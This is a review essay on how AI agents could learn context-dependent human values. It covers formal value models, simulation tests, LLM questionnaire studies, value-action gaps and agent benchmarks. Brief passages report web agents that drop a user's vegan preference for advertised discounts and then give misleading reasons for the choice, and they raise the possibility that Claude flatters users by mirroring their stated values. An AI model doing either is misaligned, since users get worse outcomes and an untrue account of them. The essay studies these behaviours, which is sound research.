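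Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to answers, because answering is something people do. Amber may say she cares about lonely residents because she does, because it sounds kind, or because she hopes to influence the result. To believe her, an agent must still assume that people mostly describe their values sincerely and know them fairly well. This is easier to accept than the assumption that every choice is perfectly rational, and the agent can check it against what Amber does later.

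Asking people about their values also leaves the problem of who answers. In the Covid-19 consultation, a sample recruited to match the Dutch population by age and sex recommended options that raised the pressure on health care by 28% on average, compared with 32% among people who had joined on their own initiative. Every further question takes time, and the people who keep answering may be those with the strongest opinions. Language models cannot simply replace the people who don't answer. In Re³Culture, models simulating members of the four communities gave less diverse answers than real people did, and those answers disproportionately reflected particular subgroups.

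Some of the people with the most at stake cannot say what they value. A nursing-home resident with advanced dementia may be unable to say whether she would accept a greater risk of infection to hold her daughter's hand. The daughter can speak for her, but the agent would then learn what the daughter values, or what she believes her mother would have wanted.

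## Formal models that give general values a meaning in context

Even if the daughter knows that her mother puts contact with her family above safety, an agent can't choose between a daily visit behind glass and a weekly visit with an embrace. It has to know how much contact each option provides, and how much extra contact would make up for a given risk of infection.

An agent therefore needs a grounding, a set of weights and a decision rule as well as a list of values. The grounding scores each option on each value. The weights express how much each value matters to the person, which may vary by context. The decision rule turns the scores and weights into a choice, and determines whether a large gain in one value can make up for a loss in another. Computer scientists have built formal models of all three. Most of these models are versions of the layered view, in which an agent keeps general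 values and interprets them in each context.

### Fairness in a mutual-aid app

*A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, AAMAS 2024) represents a value as a diagram that runs from the abstract to the concrete. The value's name, such as fairness, is at the top, narrower interpretations are below it, and *properties*, which are conditions that software can check, are at the bottom.

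Their example is uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks, such as covering a shift or lending chairs for a party. The designers first discussed it with a community of single mothers, who took fairness to mean balanced give and take. They wanted to keep out members who always asked for help and never offered it. Later the designers talked to a group that supports older people. Balanced give and take would have been wrong there, since the older people mostly ask for help without volunteering. This group took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The mothers' community then adopted that idea alongside its own.

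The table shows the importance that each group gives to three properties in the example, on a scale from −1 (opposed) to 1.

| Property | Single mothers, after the revision | Group supporting older people |
|---|---|---|
| Members offer help as often as they ask for it | 0.8 | 0 |
| Members actually give help as often as they ask for it | 0 | 0 |
| Volunteers share the tasks evenly | 0.7 | 0.9 |

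The difference between the first two properties affects who gets help. Some members may volunteer repeatedly without anyone choosing them. If the app counts only the help they gave, it will stop them from asking for help. Osman and d'Inverno suggest that a community might discover this through experience and start counting offers instead.

To judge how well a community lives up to its idea of fairness, they combine the properties:

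alignment = (*I*₁ × *s*₁ + *I*₂ × *s*₂ + … + *I*ₙ × *s*ₙ) / *n*

Here *I* is the importance of a property, *s* is the degree to which the community satisfies it, and *n* is the number of properties. Suppose balanced give and take has an importance of 1 and the community satisfies it to a degree of 0.5, while the even division of tasks has an importance of 0.5 and the community satisfies it to a degree of 0.9. The community's alignment with fairness is then (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9)/2, or 0.475.

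The formula divides by the number of properties rather than by their total importance. If the community adds a third property with an importance of 0.1 and satisfies it perfectly, its alignment therefore falls to 0.35, although nothing has become less fair. If the formula divided by total importance, the score would rise from 0.63 to 0.66. Osman and d'Inverno offer the formula as only one possible implementation.

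The published definition of give and take also seems to contain an error. The written description defines fairness as not asking for more help than one volunteers, but under the formula a member satisfies the property when requests divided by offers is greater than 1. Software that followed the formula would reward as fair someone who asked for help ten times and offered it twice, the kind of member the mothers wanted to keep out. Users who saw only the name of the value would have no way to notice. This is a good reason to show them the properties, particularly since Osman and d'Inverno expect users to agree on the abstract ideas and engineers to define the properties.

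As with honour and duelling, the framework does not limit what a group may count as fairness. A community could even add the property that long-standing members get help first. The framework also requires the importance of a general value to be an average of the importance of its interpretations. Someone who cares passionately about fairness but rejects every available interpretation would therefore appear not to care about it. Osman and d'Inverno illustrate the framework with the app but do not test whether members find its scores fair. They are also applying it to four values from medical ethics with doctors at a Barcelona hospital.

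### Weights that depend on the context

In the app, a new context changes which properties count. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, keep the grounding fixed and let the context change only the weights. Their model scores an option like this:

*A*ⱼ(*c*, *e*) = *W*ⱼ(*c*) · *G*(*e*)

- *j* is the person, *c* the context and *e* the option.
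- *G*(*e*) is the grounding, a list of the option's scores with one score for each value. Everyone in the society shares it.
- *W*ⱼ(*c*) is the list of weights that person *j* gives to those values in context *c*. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1.
- The dot means multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results.
- *A*ⱼ(*c*, *e*) is the option's overall score for that person in that context.

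The agent works out the scores from features of the option and the weights from features of the context. When someone chooses a route, for example, the agent could score each route on ecology by using its length and average speed to estimate carbon dioxide emissions. The weights might depend on whether the trip is for business or leisure.

Suppose the two values in the town are security and the protection of nature. Option X, turbines on the ridge, scores 0.9 for security and 0.2 for nature. Option Y, solar panels on the warehouse roofs, scores 0.3 for security and 0.8 for nature. The weight one resident gives each value depends on whether a foreign supplier has recently cut its gas exports.

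| Context | Weights for security and nature | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a cut in supply | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69 | 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45 |
| An ordinary year | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41 | 0.09 + 0.56 = 0.65 |

Her choice reverses even though the values and scores stay the same. With these scores, she prefers the turbines whenever her weight for security is above 0.5. So the model can represent someone whose priorities change with circumstances without needing a new list of values each time.

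An agent would learn the grounding from experts, who would compare options on one value at a time, saying for instance which of two routes is more ecological. It would learn each person's weights from the choices that person made in various contexts. Learning the grounding takes priority, because an agent free to adjust the grounding and the weights together could improve its predictions of a resident's choices by changing what "security" means.

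The model could also react to irrelevant details of the context, such as by weighting someone's values differently at 9:00 and 9:01. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest limiting the number of contexts that trigger a change and, where possible, stating the connection between contexts and weights as readable rules. A resident could then correct a rule like "after a cut in supply, security counts for more". The 2025 paper proposes this design but does not implement or test it.

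### What the rule for choosing allows

Both models add up scores, so a plan can make up for harm to one value by doing well on another. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*) gives an example with two car routes. The route through the city centre scores −1.8 for efficiency, because of the time it takes, and −2.0 for sustainability, because of the fuel it uses. The motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so she takes the motorway even though it is slower and she cares more about speed.

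That is reasonable if she would accept a slightly longer trip to save a lot of fuel. But the result depends on the units, as the article warns. If the times are in hours, switching to half-hours doubles the efficiency scores and changes the totals to −9.2 and −9.6, so the same weights now select the city route. "Twice as important" therefore means nothing until someone has fixed the scales. An agent would do better to ask how many extra minutes she would drive to save a litre of fuel.

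Some values may call for a decision rule that doesn't add up scores. If the town refuses any plan that scores below 0.3 for nature, it must reject the turbines, however much weight a resident gives to security. Osman and d'Inverno point out that a property can concern an act itself, such as a ban on lying. But in their averaging formula, a lie would only lower the total, and enough good elsewhere could outweigh it. A designer who wants an absolute ban has to write it into the decision rule as well as the grounding.

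*Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) arranges values in an order of precedence with three levels. It surveys more than 200 publications, mainly about systems in which several agents built on language models work together. The macro level holds values meant for everyone, and draws on Schwartz's ten values and moral foundations theory. The meso level holds the values of a country, an industry or a culture, and the micro level holds those of an organisation and its tasks. Higher levels constrain lower ones. For example, a company's recruitment software should satisfy the law, equal treatment and privacy before it looks for the best candidates. Amazon's CV-screening system, which the company abandoned, failed to treat applicants equally because it discriminated against women.

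The more specialised a system is, the more levels it has to satisfy. The town's agent would have to satisfy all three levels, which are universal values, national energy policy and the municipality's own aims. Zeng and colleagues think a general-purpose system need only follow universal values at first. This requirement seems too weak, because people can use a general chatbot in the same local disputes as a specialised one.

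A designer can use the levels to decide whose standards to consult and which to put first, but the levels don't provide a grounding. Privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability appear in the survey's universal lists, and nearly the same words appear at the micro level, in the principles of a drug company and a simulated law firm. Someone still has to say what fairness requires of the law firm. Zeng and colleagues also leave out the values of individuals, so the scheme has no place for the residents' own weights. Precedence doesn't remove every conflict either, since a national demand for transparency may clash with an organisation's need to keep its data private.

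### Tests with simulated agents

The 2026 journal article tested whether software could learn a grounding and weights in two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise chooses among five actions, such as evacuating people or preparing equipment. The two values are professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, and proximity, meaning saving lives no matter what. Evacuating people normally scores 1 for proximity, but its professionalism score falls by 0.2 with each step up in fire intensity. A shared grounding can therefore also depend on circumstances, as long as everyone agrees on how they matter. In the second simulation, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network, and the values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

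To learn the grounding, the software saw pairs of action sequences, along with a number for how much better one of them served a given value. If the two sequences have alignments *a* and *b* with the value, the number is:

*y* = *e*^*a* / (*e*^*a* + *e*^*b*)

where *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. When the alignments are equal, *y* is 0.5, and when *a* is higher by 1, *y* is about 0.73. The software needs these degrees because merely knowing that one route is greener doesn't tell it how much comfort the difference is worth. After training on 10,000 pairs for the fire and 7,000 for the roads, the learned groundings ordered new pairs almost as the true ones did, for every set of weights the researchers tried. The accuracy was about 99% for the fire and 100% for the roads.

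The software then estimated each simulated agent's weights from its behaviour, by searching for weights that would make an agent choose each action as often as the observed agent did. For the firefighters, it found the true weights to within about 0.002. For the drivers, it reproduced their routes perfectly but sometimes got the weights wrong. One driver's true weights were 0 for sustainability, 0.33 for comfort and 0.67 for efficiency, but the software estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Fast roads in the simulation also tend to save fuel, so a driver who wants to save time and one who wants to save fuel often take the same route, and the software can't always infer their weights from their routes. The error would matter if a new motorway let drivers save time by burning more fuel.

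These tests were easier than real use would be. The simulated agents chose by maximising a weighted sum of fixed scores, exactly as the model assumes people do. When estimating the weights, the researchers also gave the software the agents' complete decision rules, whereas an AI agent in real use would see only a sample of someone's trips. The results show that the method can recover a model of this form when one exists. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far the results apply to real data, and they leave weights that change with context to future work.

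A related method groups agents with similar weights and learns one way of behaving for each group. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, the groups' weights matched about 97% of the simulated firefighters' comparisons. In a driving simulation with the values of achievement, safety and comfort, they matched 91%.

### A test on train travellers

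The best evidence from real people comes from *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*. It uses data on 388 travellers in Switzerland, who each made nine choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed three values guided the choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They defined a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and shorter intervals. In the 28% of cases where one route had fewer changes and the other had shorter intervals, the software determined which was more comfortable.

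A single set of weights for all travellers matched 80.7% of their choices, but it put nearly all the weight on comfort. The researchers suspect that the software exploited the cases they had left open. If so, "comfort" partly meant whatever the travellers chose, and its high weight is weak evidence of how much they cared about comfort.

With three sets of weights, the match rose to 84.5%, or about one more correct choice for every three travellers. The largest group, with about 262 people, still cared mostly about comfort. About 88 people gave most weight to time, and about 38 to cost. The software had no information about why people were travelling, but 23% of those who gave most weight to time were on business, compared with 9% of all travellers. In the cost group, 16% were going shopping, compared with 8% overall.

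We would expect this if the purpose of a trip changes people's weights. But each traveller reported only one purpose, so the data cannot show whether anyone's weights change from one trip to the next. Business travellers may have different weights from other travellers whatever the purpose of their trip. For instance, the time group's average income was about 10% above the overall average. To test the contextual model, researchers would have to observe the same people on trips with different purposes, such as work meetings and shopping.

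### When people disagree about what a value means

The software reproduced the researchers' definitions of time, cost and comfort perfectly, but nobody had asked the travellers how they defined these values. A traveller with heavy luggage might care about changes and not at all about the intervals between trains, and another might think of comfort as a quiet carriage, which the data do not include.

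All the learning models above share this weakness, because they assume that people broadly agree on what each value means. Suppose two residents both give security a weight of 0.7 and nature 0.3. The first measures security by how much electricity the town produces itself, so she scores the turbines 0.9 on security and they win by 0.69 to 0.45, as before. The second measures it by how rarely the power fails. She scores the turbines only 0.4, because the wind drops, and the solar panels 0.3, as the first resident does. The turbines' total falls to 0.34, below the panels' 0.45, so she chooses the panels.

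If an agent applies the first resident's grounding to both residents, it can explain the second resident's choice only by giving her a weight for security below 0.5. It will record that she cares more about nature than security, when the opposite is true. In the next decision, it may then underestimate how much she wants better flood defences.

The 2026 article acknowledges that its assumption of a shared grounding may fail in multicultural societies. It argues that people do agree in some fields, such as medicine, and that weights are comparable only if they refer to the same thing. Without a shared grounding, a weight of 0.7 for security would not mean the same for both residents. The point about comparability is correct, but it doesn't make people agree. Even in medicine, a doctor and a patient's family may both value the patient's welfare and disagree about whether another month on a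 ventilator serves it.

The methods for groups do include a measure of agreement, which they call coherence:

coherence = 1 − average share of comparisons on which a person disagrees with the shared grounding

To use it, an agent asks people to compare plans on one value at a time, for instance which plan makes the town more secure. Average coherence can be high even when a minority consistently disagrees. If nine in ten residents always agree with the shared grounding and the tenth always disagrees, coherence is 0.9, which looks like near-consensus. Low coherence can reflect either disagreement or errors in learning. In the driving simulation, all the simulated agents shared one grounding by design, but coherence for comfort was only 0.75 because of the learning method. With real residents, an agent couldn't easily tell such an error from a disagreement.

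The agent could look at each person's answers instead of the average. If the residents split over which plan is more secure, it could keep both groundings, call them "local supply" and "no power cuts", and ask everyone to weigh the two. The second resident could then say that she wants the lights to stay on and doesn't much mind where the electricity comes from. At that point the agent would be working with context-specific values.

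## Tests of language models and records of their use

The priorities of an agent built on a language model, if it has any, depend on billions of parameters that nobody can read as a list of values and their weights. Researchers therefore have to infer the agent's priorities from what the model writes and does. The easiest method is to give the model a questionnaire designed for people. If the answers predicted how the model would handle energy plans, the town council could check its general values once and then use the model for every subject.

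### Questionnaires for models

In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) gave five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B, all 56 items of the Schwartz Value Survey. A model's answer can change with the wording, so they asked each question in eight versions and averaged the ratings. They asked about the value directly in half of the versions and about a person who holds it in the other half, as in the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

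Unlike Schwartz's, their questionnaire placed each item in one of 28 contexts, made by combining seven countries with four uses of AI, such as healthcare. It asked whether AI assistants should align with the value in that context, whereas Schwartz's asks whether the value guides the respondent's own life. People often endorsed national security, for example, while the models largely rejected it. But only 112 people answered, four for each context, so the comparison includes little human data. The researchers' main measure also reduced each average rating to "agree" or "disagree". If a model agrees with both security and self-direction, that measure doesn't show which it would put first, and the council needs to know this when two plans conflict.

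In September 2026, a much larger study tried to settle whether models have values at all. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, used 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey that covers religion, politics and economic life. They marked each question with the Schwartz values that it counts for or against. A model's score for a value is then roughly:

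score for value *v* = *w*₁ × *r*₁ + *w*₂ × *r*₂ + … + *w*₂₄₂ × *r*₂₄₂

Here *r* is the model's average response to a question, converted to a common scale. The weight *w* is 1 if the question counts towards the value, −1 if it counts against it and 0 if it is unrelated.

The researchers asked 106 models every survey question under each of 625 backgrounds. The backgrounds combined five levels each of economic situation, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. This took about 150,000 queries per model. The researchers then compared the models' scores with those of about 95,000 people who had answered the survey.

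The advanced models had values similar to one another's and unlike those of any national population. Of the 12 closed models in the main comparison, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, nine came closest to a type of person who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction and makes up only 10.5% of the human sample. The closed models were on average 0.98 away from the human average, while the typical distance between people was 0.53. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have values, meaning a latent and stable structure of preferences, which they call a concentrated "value core".

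The core values are less stable than their name suggests. When the background changed, scores for power, stimulation and hedonism shifted most, while those for universalism and benevolence hardly moved. Stimulation, one of the less stable values, was the top value for nine of the 12 closed models. Its score may also depend on very few questions. When the researchers tried several ways of changing two smaller models' values, every shift in stimulation was a multiple of one eighth, which is consistent with a score based on a few coarse answers. A single targeted instruction raised one model's score for power from 0.44 to 0.85.

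The comparison with whole nations also makes the models look steadier than they may be. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less than the most uniform national population. But a model given 625 backgrounds is more like one person answering 625 times than like a country, and nobody gave the human respondents those backgrounds. Zhang and colleagues also describe the closed models as more tightly concentrated, but they report a larger average spread for closed models (0.159) than for open ones (0.110).

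### Whether stated values predict choices

Even a perfectly stable score would be of little use to the council if it didn't predict what the model does in a particular context. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested this with seven models in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health or religion, to make 132 scenarios, and paired each with the 56 Schwartz values. For every pairing, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, giving 14,784 actions. People from nine of the countries checked a sample of 90 and judged that 88% reflected the intended stance.

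In the first task, the model had to imagine being from the country and state how much it agreed with the value in that context. In the second, it had to choose between the two actions. In one scenario, about religion in the United States, a model agreed with being loyal but then chose to criticise members of its religious group in public whenever it disagreed with them, rather than support them every time.

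The table shows how often results on the two tasks differed across the 7,392 pairings of a value with a scenario. The last column gives the F1 score, which here measures how well a model's rejection of values matched its choice of actions against them.

| Model | Agreed with the value but chose the action against it | Disagreed with the value but chose the action for it | Share of pairings mismatched | F1 |
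|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 802 | 284 | 15% | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 415 | 729 | 15% | 0.56 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 497 | 695 | 16% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 789 | 413 | 16% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19% | 0.18 |

Shen and colleagues call the gap between the models' stated values and their actions substantial, mainly because the F1 scores are low. The mismatch rates look much better because the models agreed with most values and usually chose the matching action. F1 ignores all those easy cases and counts only the rarer disagreements.

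Neither figure shows whether first asking a model about its values would help the council predict its actions, but a rough calculation from the table suggests it would hardly help for GPT-4o-mini. The model's F1 of 0.564 and 1,144 mismatches imply about 740 pairings in which it rejected the value and also chose the action against it. In another 415 it agreed with the value but acted against it, so it chose the action against the value about 1,155 times in total. Someone who ignored its stated values and always predicted the action in favour would have been wrong that many times, compared with 1,144 times for someone who relied on them.

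For GPT-3.5-turbo, predicting from the stated values produced 1,421 errors, compared with about 190 for the simple guess. The stated values helped most with some models that had lower F1 scores than GPT-4o-mini. For Claude Sonnet 4, they would have cut the errors from about 1,290 to 1,106. These figures are estimates, since the published F1 scores are averages over countries or topics, but they suggest that a model's answers about its values added little to the assumption that it would do the respectable thing.

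A mismatch may not mean that a model acted against its values. In a scenario about work in India, a model rejected "social power", which the researchers defined as control over others and dominance. It then chose an action in which a manager makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. Many people who dislike domination would do the same. The test counts this as a gap because whoever wrote the action treated running a team as an expression of social power. The model may have linked the value to different actions.

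Because the models were told to imagine being from a particular country, a model's rejection of a value "as a Nigerian" may be a prediction of what Nigerians think rather than a statement of its own values. GPT-4o-mini's F1 was 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines. Its values and actions may diverge more in some cultures, or it may have less information about Filipinos and predict their views differently in the two tasks. People's general values are also poor predictors of single acts, so a gap of this size between values and actions wouldn't make models unusual.

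### Agents that act

Choosing a sentence that describes an action is still closer to answering a questionnaire than to acting. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tasks to carry out with software tools in 394 simulated environments. Each of the 4,335 tasks puts two values in conflict without naming them. To take an invented example, a mother might ask a hotel's booking agent for her adult son's room number, which the agent could look up. Giving her the number favours family loyalty, while offering to pass on a message favours privacy.

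Psychologists reviewed every task, along with two model solutions, one for each value. A language model then scored the agent's steps against a list of observable behaviours, giving each behaviour 0, 1 or 2 points. An agent's adherence to a value in one task, before rescaling, is:

adherence = (*w*₁ × *y*₁ + … + *w*ₙ × *y*ₙ) / (2 × (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ))

where *y* is the score for a behaviour and *w* is its weight. Suppose the list for family loyalty has two behaviours with weights of 2 and 1. An agent that scores 2 on the first and 1 on the second has an adherence of (4 + 1)/6, or 0.83. If its adherence to privacy is 0.17, the task counts as a win for family loyalty.

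From many such contests, the researchers estimated a strength, θ, for each value:

chance that *v* wins against *u* = θᵥ / (θᵥ + θᵤ)

If security has a strength of 3 and hedonism a strength of 1, the agent should favour security in three out of four conflicts between them. This is closer to what the council needs than a list of values the model agrees with, because it shows which value takes priority when two conflict.

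The 14 agents had similar priorities. On a questionnaire-based version of Schwartz's values, security ranked in the top three for ten of them, while benevolence, conformity and hedonism tended to rank last. On another inventory, family loyalty ranked in the top two for ten agents, and privacy ranked in the bottom two for all 14.

Dong and colleagues also gave four models the same items both as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out. The models' priorities differed greatly between the two formats. This is the most direct evidence in this section that a questionnaire score may not carry over to an agent, because the model and the conflict stayed the same. The difference might still come partly from the tools. An agent with a search function will probably use it, and a judge may count the search as a sign of valuing knowledge or caution. The paper also proves that values measured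 in the two formats are the same when the formats produce the same distribution of behaviour, but only experiments can show whether they do.

An agent's values also depend on its harness, the program that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. Dong and colleagues compared four harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, and found that the effects of the harness and the model on an agent's values didn't simply add together. Skills, which are written instructions that users can attach to an agent, changed its values more than the harness did. So even a council that had tested a model thoroughly would have to test again after changing the harness.

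Web pages can have a similar influence. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) studies four agents that operate websites by clicking and typing. The agents carried out 14 tasks on copies of six sites, including Amazon and Airbnb. On the copy of Amazon, for example, an agent might shop for milk, with some products carrying badges such as "best seller". Each agent was given one of 12 personas, which expressed either a value, such as universalism, or a preference, such as choosing vegan options. In a further condition, the agent got no such guidance.

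Agents with a persona used more of the relevant filters and mostly reached results that fitted it. Agents without a persona took the shortest path and leaned towards frugality and conformity. Discounts and advertisements often overrode the persona. When this happened, the agents stopped searching sooner and gave reasons that made their choice sound consistent with the value.

A discount is no reason to buy dairy milk for someone who asked for vegan products, so buying it looks like a failure. The agents' apparent frugality is harder to interpret, because an agent that only picks what stands out will look frugal if it buys items with red discount labels and conformist if it buys items labelled "popular choice". Only six of the 14 tasks had such labels, so comparing them with the other eight would help show whether the agents were attending to price or colour.

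### Values in real conversations

Tests show what models do in situations that researchers thought of, while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has records of situations that users brought to its models. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) began with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used another Claude model to remove the mainly factual conversations, which left 308,210. Asking whether an SQL query is correct would count as factual, but asking whether to change careers would not.

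Claude 3.5 Sonnet then labelled each value in the conversations with one to four words. The researchers defined a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response. If a user complained that her job didn't match her role, and Claude suggested that she reshape the role herself, the label might be "personal agency". To protect users' privacy, the method counted their values only if they stated them explicitly. Nobody read the conversations in the sample, and the software discarded labels that came from only a few of them. In a separate check, human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the labels.

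The method produced 3,307 values for Claude and 2,483 for users. The five most common of Claude's values were helpfulness (found in 23.4% of the conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Three quarters of the values each appeared in fewer than about 120 conversations (0.04%).

Many of the rarer values belonged mainly to particular tasks. "Healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect" stood out in advice about relationships, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in discussions of the ethics of technology. To find such links, Huang and colleagues calculated a residual for each value and task:

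residual = (*O* − *E*) / √(*E* × (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*))

*O* is the number of times the value appeared in the task, and *E* is the number expected if the two were unrelated. *p* and *q* are the value's and the task's shares of all mentions. Suppose a value makes up 1% of 10,000 mentions and a task makes up 2%. Then *E* is 2, and if the value appeared 20 times in the task, the residual is about 12.9. The researchers treated residuals above 4.33 as significant.

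The residual was 24.55 between historical accuracy and controversial events, and 20.73 between creative collaboration and writing science fiction. Huang and colleagues take this to mean that the first link is stronger. But residuals also grow with the amount of data. Ten times as many mentions in the same proportions would raise the residual in the example to 40.9 without making the link any stronger. The residuals are therefore good evidence that the links exist, but weaker evidence of which is strongest.

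The list also shows that one general value can take different forms in different contexts. Autonomy appeared as personal autonomy, team autonomy, patient autonomy and learner autonomy. At work, it concerned how well a team performs, and in healthcare, it came with ethical limits. A questionnaire that asked a model to rate "autonomy" would combine all four. Huang and colleagues found a counterpart on their list for each of Schwartz's values, but few of the human value models they examined had a counterpart for "logical coherence" or "strategic thinking". A general list made for people may therefore leave out much of what guides an assistant's answers.

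Some of these labels, such as clarity and technical excellence, are values only in a loose sense, closer to standards for doing a job well than to ideals people live by. A label may also reflect the topic more than the value, as in the Dutch experiment on annotation. Any sensible conversation about a controversial battle will mention accuracy, and one about a difficult boyfriend will mention boundaries. Claude models did the labelling, and they may have been inclined to find helpfulness. The labels also show which considerations came up, but not which would take priority. An answer about energy that mentioned both landscape and independence would get both labels, whichever plan it favoured.

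### Where the tests and the records disagree

Some values recur across contexts in both the tests and the records of use. Zhang and colleagues found a common profile in models' survey answers, Dong and colleagues found one in agents' actions, and Huang and colleagues found that Claude's most common values also varied least across contexts. But the recurring values differ between the studies. Stimulation ranked first in the survey answers of most closed models, security was near the top for most agents, and helpfulness and professionalism were the most common values in Claude's conversations. Hedonism was among the top three values for GPT-5 in the survey but near the bottom for most agents.

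The studies covered different model versions, which explains some of this, but their methods probably explain more. A survey question about how to live gives a model the chance to endorse adventure, whereas an agent managing somebody's files mostly has chances to be careful. Values such as professionalism could not have ranked highest in the survey study because they aren't on Schwartz's list. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving one model the survey, the agent tasks and a sample of ordinary requests, and scoring all three with the same list of values.

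The two sources also cover different parts of a model's work. Every task in Agent-ValueBench contains a conflict, whereas Claude resisted the user's values, mildly or strongly, in only 5.4% of the real conversations. It stated its own values more openly when it resisted, and strong resistance mostly came when users wanted harmful or unethical content. A council that relied on the records would learn how the agent handles ordinary questions about electricity bills, but little about what it would do if a resident asked it to hide an objection from her neighbours. The council would learn more about the second case from the agent tests, though they might make such requests seem more common than they are.

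### Inconsistency and proper adaptation

A model whose priorities change between contexts may be unreliable, or it may be adapting appropriately to each context. People rank their values differently at home and at school, and a town might want an agent to give privacy more weight when it handles medical records than when it schedules roadworks. None of the studies described so far has a standard for judging which changes are right.

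*CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) uses 24 professional codes and regulatory documents as its standard for what honesty, autonomy and confidentiality require in medicine, law, finance and national security. For example, a doctor may in rare cases withhold information that would itself seriously harm the patient. A lawyer owes honesty first to the court and may never knowingly mislead it, even to help a client. A model that applied one rule of honesty to both professions would be consistent, but it would misjudge what honesty requires in at least one of them.

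The researchers wrote 107 scenarios from common templates. In one template, a competent person chooses an option that is not the best for them. This could be a medical patient who refuses an effective treatment or a financial client who insists on a poor investment. Twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered each scenario ten times. Three language models judged whether the recommended action matched the professional rule, scoring a full match as 1 and a partial match as 0.5.

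The models scored 95.9% on average, which is a good result, but most of it doesn't demonstrate adaptation because the usual rule applied in 80 of the 107 scenarios. Only 24 scenarios tested recognised exceptions. The models missed exceptions more often than they invented them. A model might also reach the right action through ordinary decency, and only 46% of the answers cited the relevant professional rule. That share ranged from 26% for Gemma 2 27B to 77% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, though the judges disagreed a good deal about what counted as citing the rule.

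A second experiment changed details that should have made no difference. Naming the profession and switching the model from decision-maker to adviser each changed the average score by about one point. The stakes had a larger effect, with models scoring 93.7% when they were high and 83.4% when they were low, though the researchers wrote both versions so that the same rule applied. The worst case was Llama 3.1 70B, which was honest with patients in 100% of the high-stakes answers and 8.8% of the low-stakes ones.

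With confidential medical information, the effect was the opposite. Ten of the 12 models did worse when the stakes were high, and Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% to 30%. In both cases, the models disclosed more as the situation became more serious. This is sensible if preventing harm is the only value, but it breaks the rule on confidentiality. An average over the two values would hide the pattern, because more disclosure raises the score for honesty and lowers it for confidentiality.

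The method depends on having the right rules, and no doctor, lawyer or other professional in these fields checked the researchers' reading of the documents. Most of the documents come from Britain, the United States or international bodies, and only three concern national security. The three models used as judges were also among the 12 tested, although the main results held whichever judge the researchers used. Still, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi are right to ask whether each change in context alters what the value requires.

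The other studies would need similar information before anyone could call their variation good or bad. Researchers would first need to know how much a model's answers vary when the task and settings stay the same. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 match emojis to tweets five times, with settings meant to reduce randomness, and more than half of the questions got inconsistent answers. A difference between an agent's priorities on energy and on schools needs explaining only if it is larger than the difference between two runs on energy.

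If the difference is larger, the researchers should check how the model interprets the value. In the scenario about religion, they could ask the model which of the two actions is more loyal. A model that picks public criticism, perhaps because a loyal member tells the group when it is wrong, has interpreted loyalty differently and acted on its interpretation. A model that picks unwavering support but still criticises the group has given loyalty a lower priority than its first answer suggested. The value-action test gives both models the same score, although the first needs a different grounding for loyalty and the second needs a different weight on it.

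Conversations raise a further problem because the user is part of the context. When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, it expressed the same value in 20.1% of cases. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is appropriate responsiveness or flattery. An experiment could distinguish the two by having two residents ask the same question about the turbines. One would say she cares about the landscape, and the other that she cares about independence. The agent may reasonably tell the first more about the view and the second more about imports. If it also gives them different estimates of how often the power will fail, it is telling them what they want to hear.

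For most of the council's decisions, no professional code specifies which details should matter, so the council would have to ask residents beforehand. It could ask, for instance, whether the agent should weigh landscape differently on the ridge and in the industrial estate, and whether it should matter that the person asking owns land there. Researchers could then write pairs of cases that differ in one such detail. If the agent changed its advice only where most residents thought it should, it would be adapting properly by the town's standards, though those standards could be unfair to the minority.

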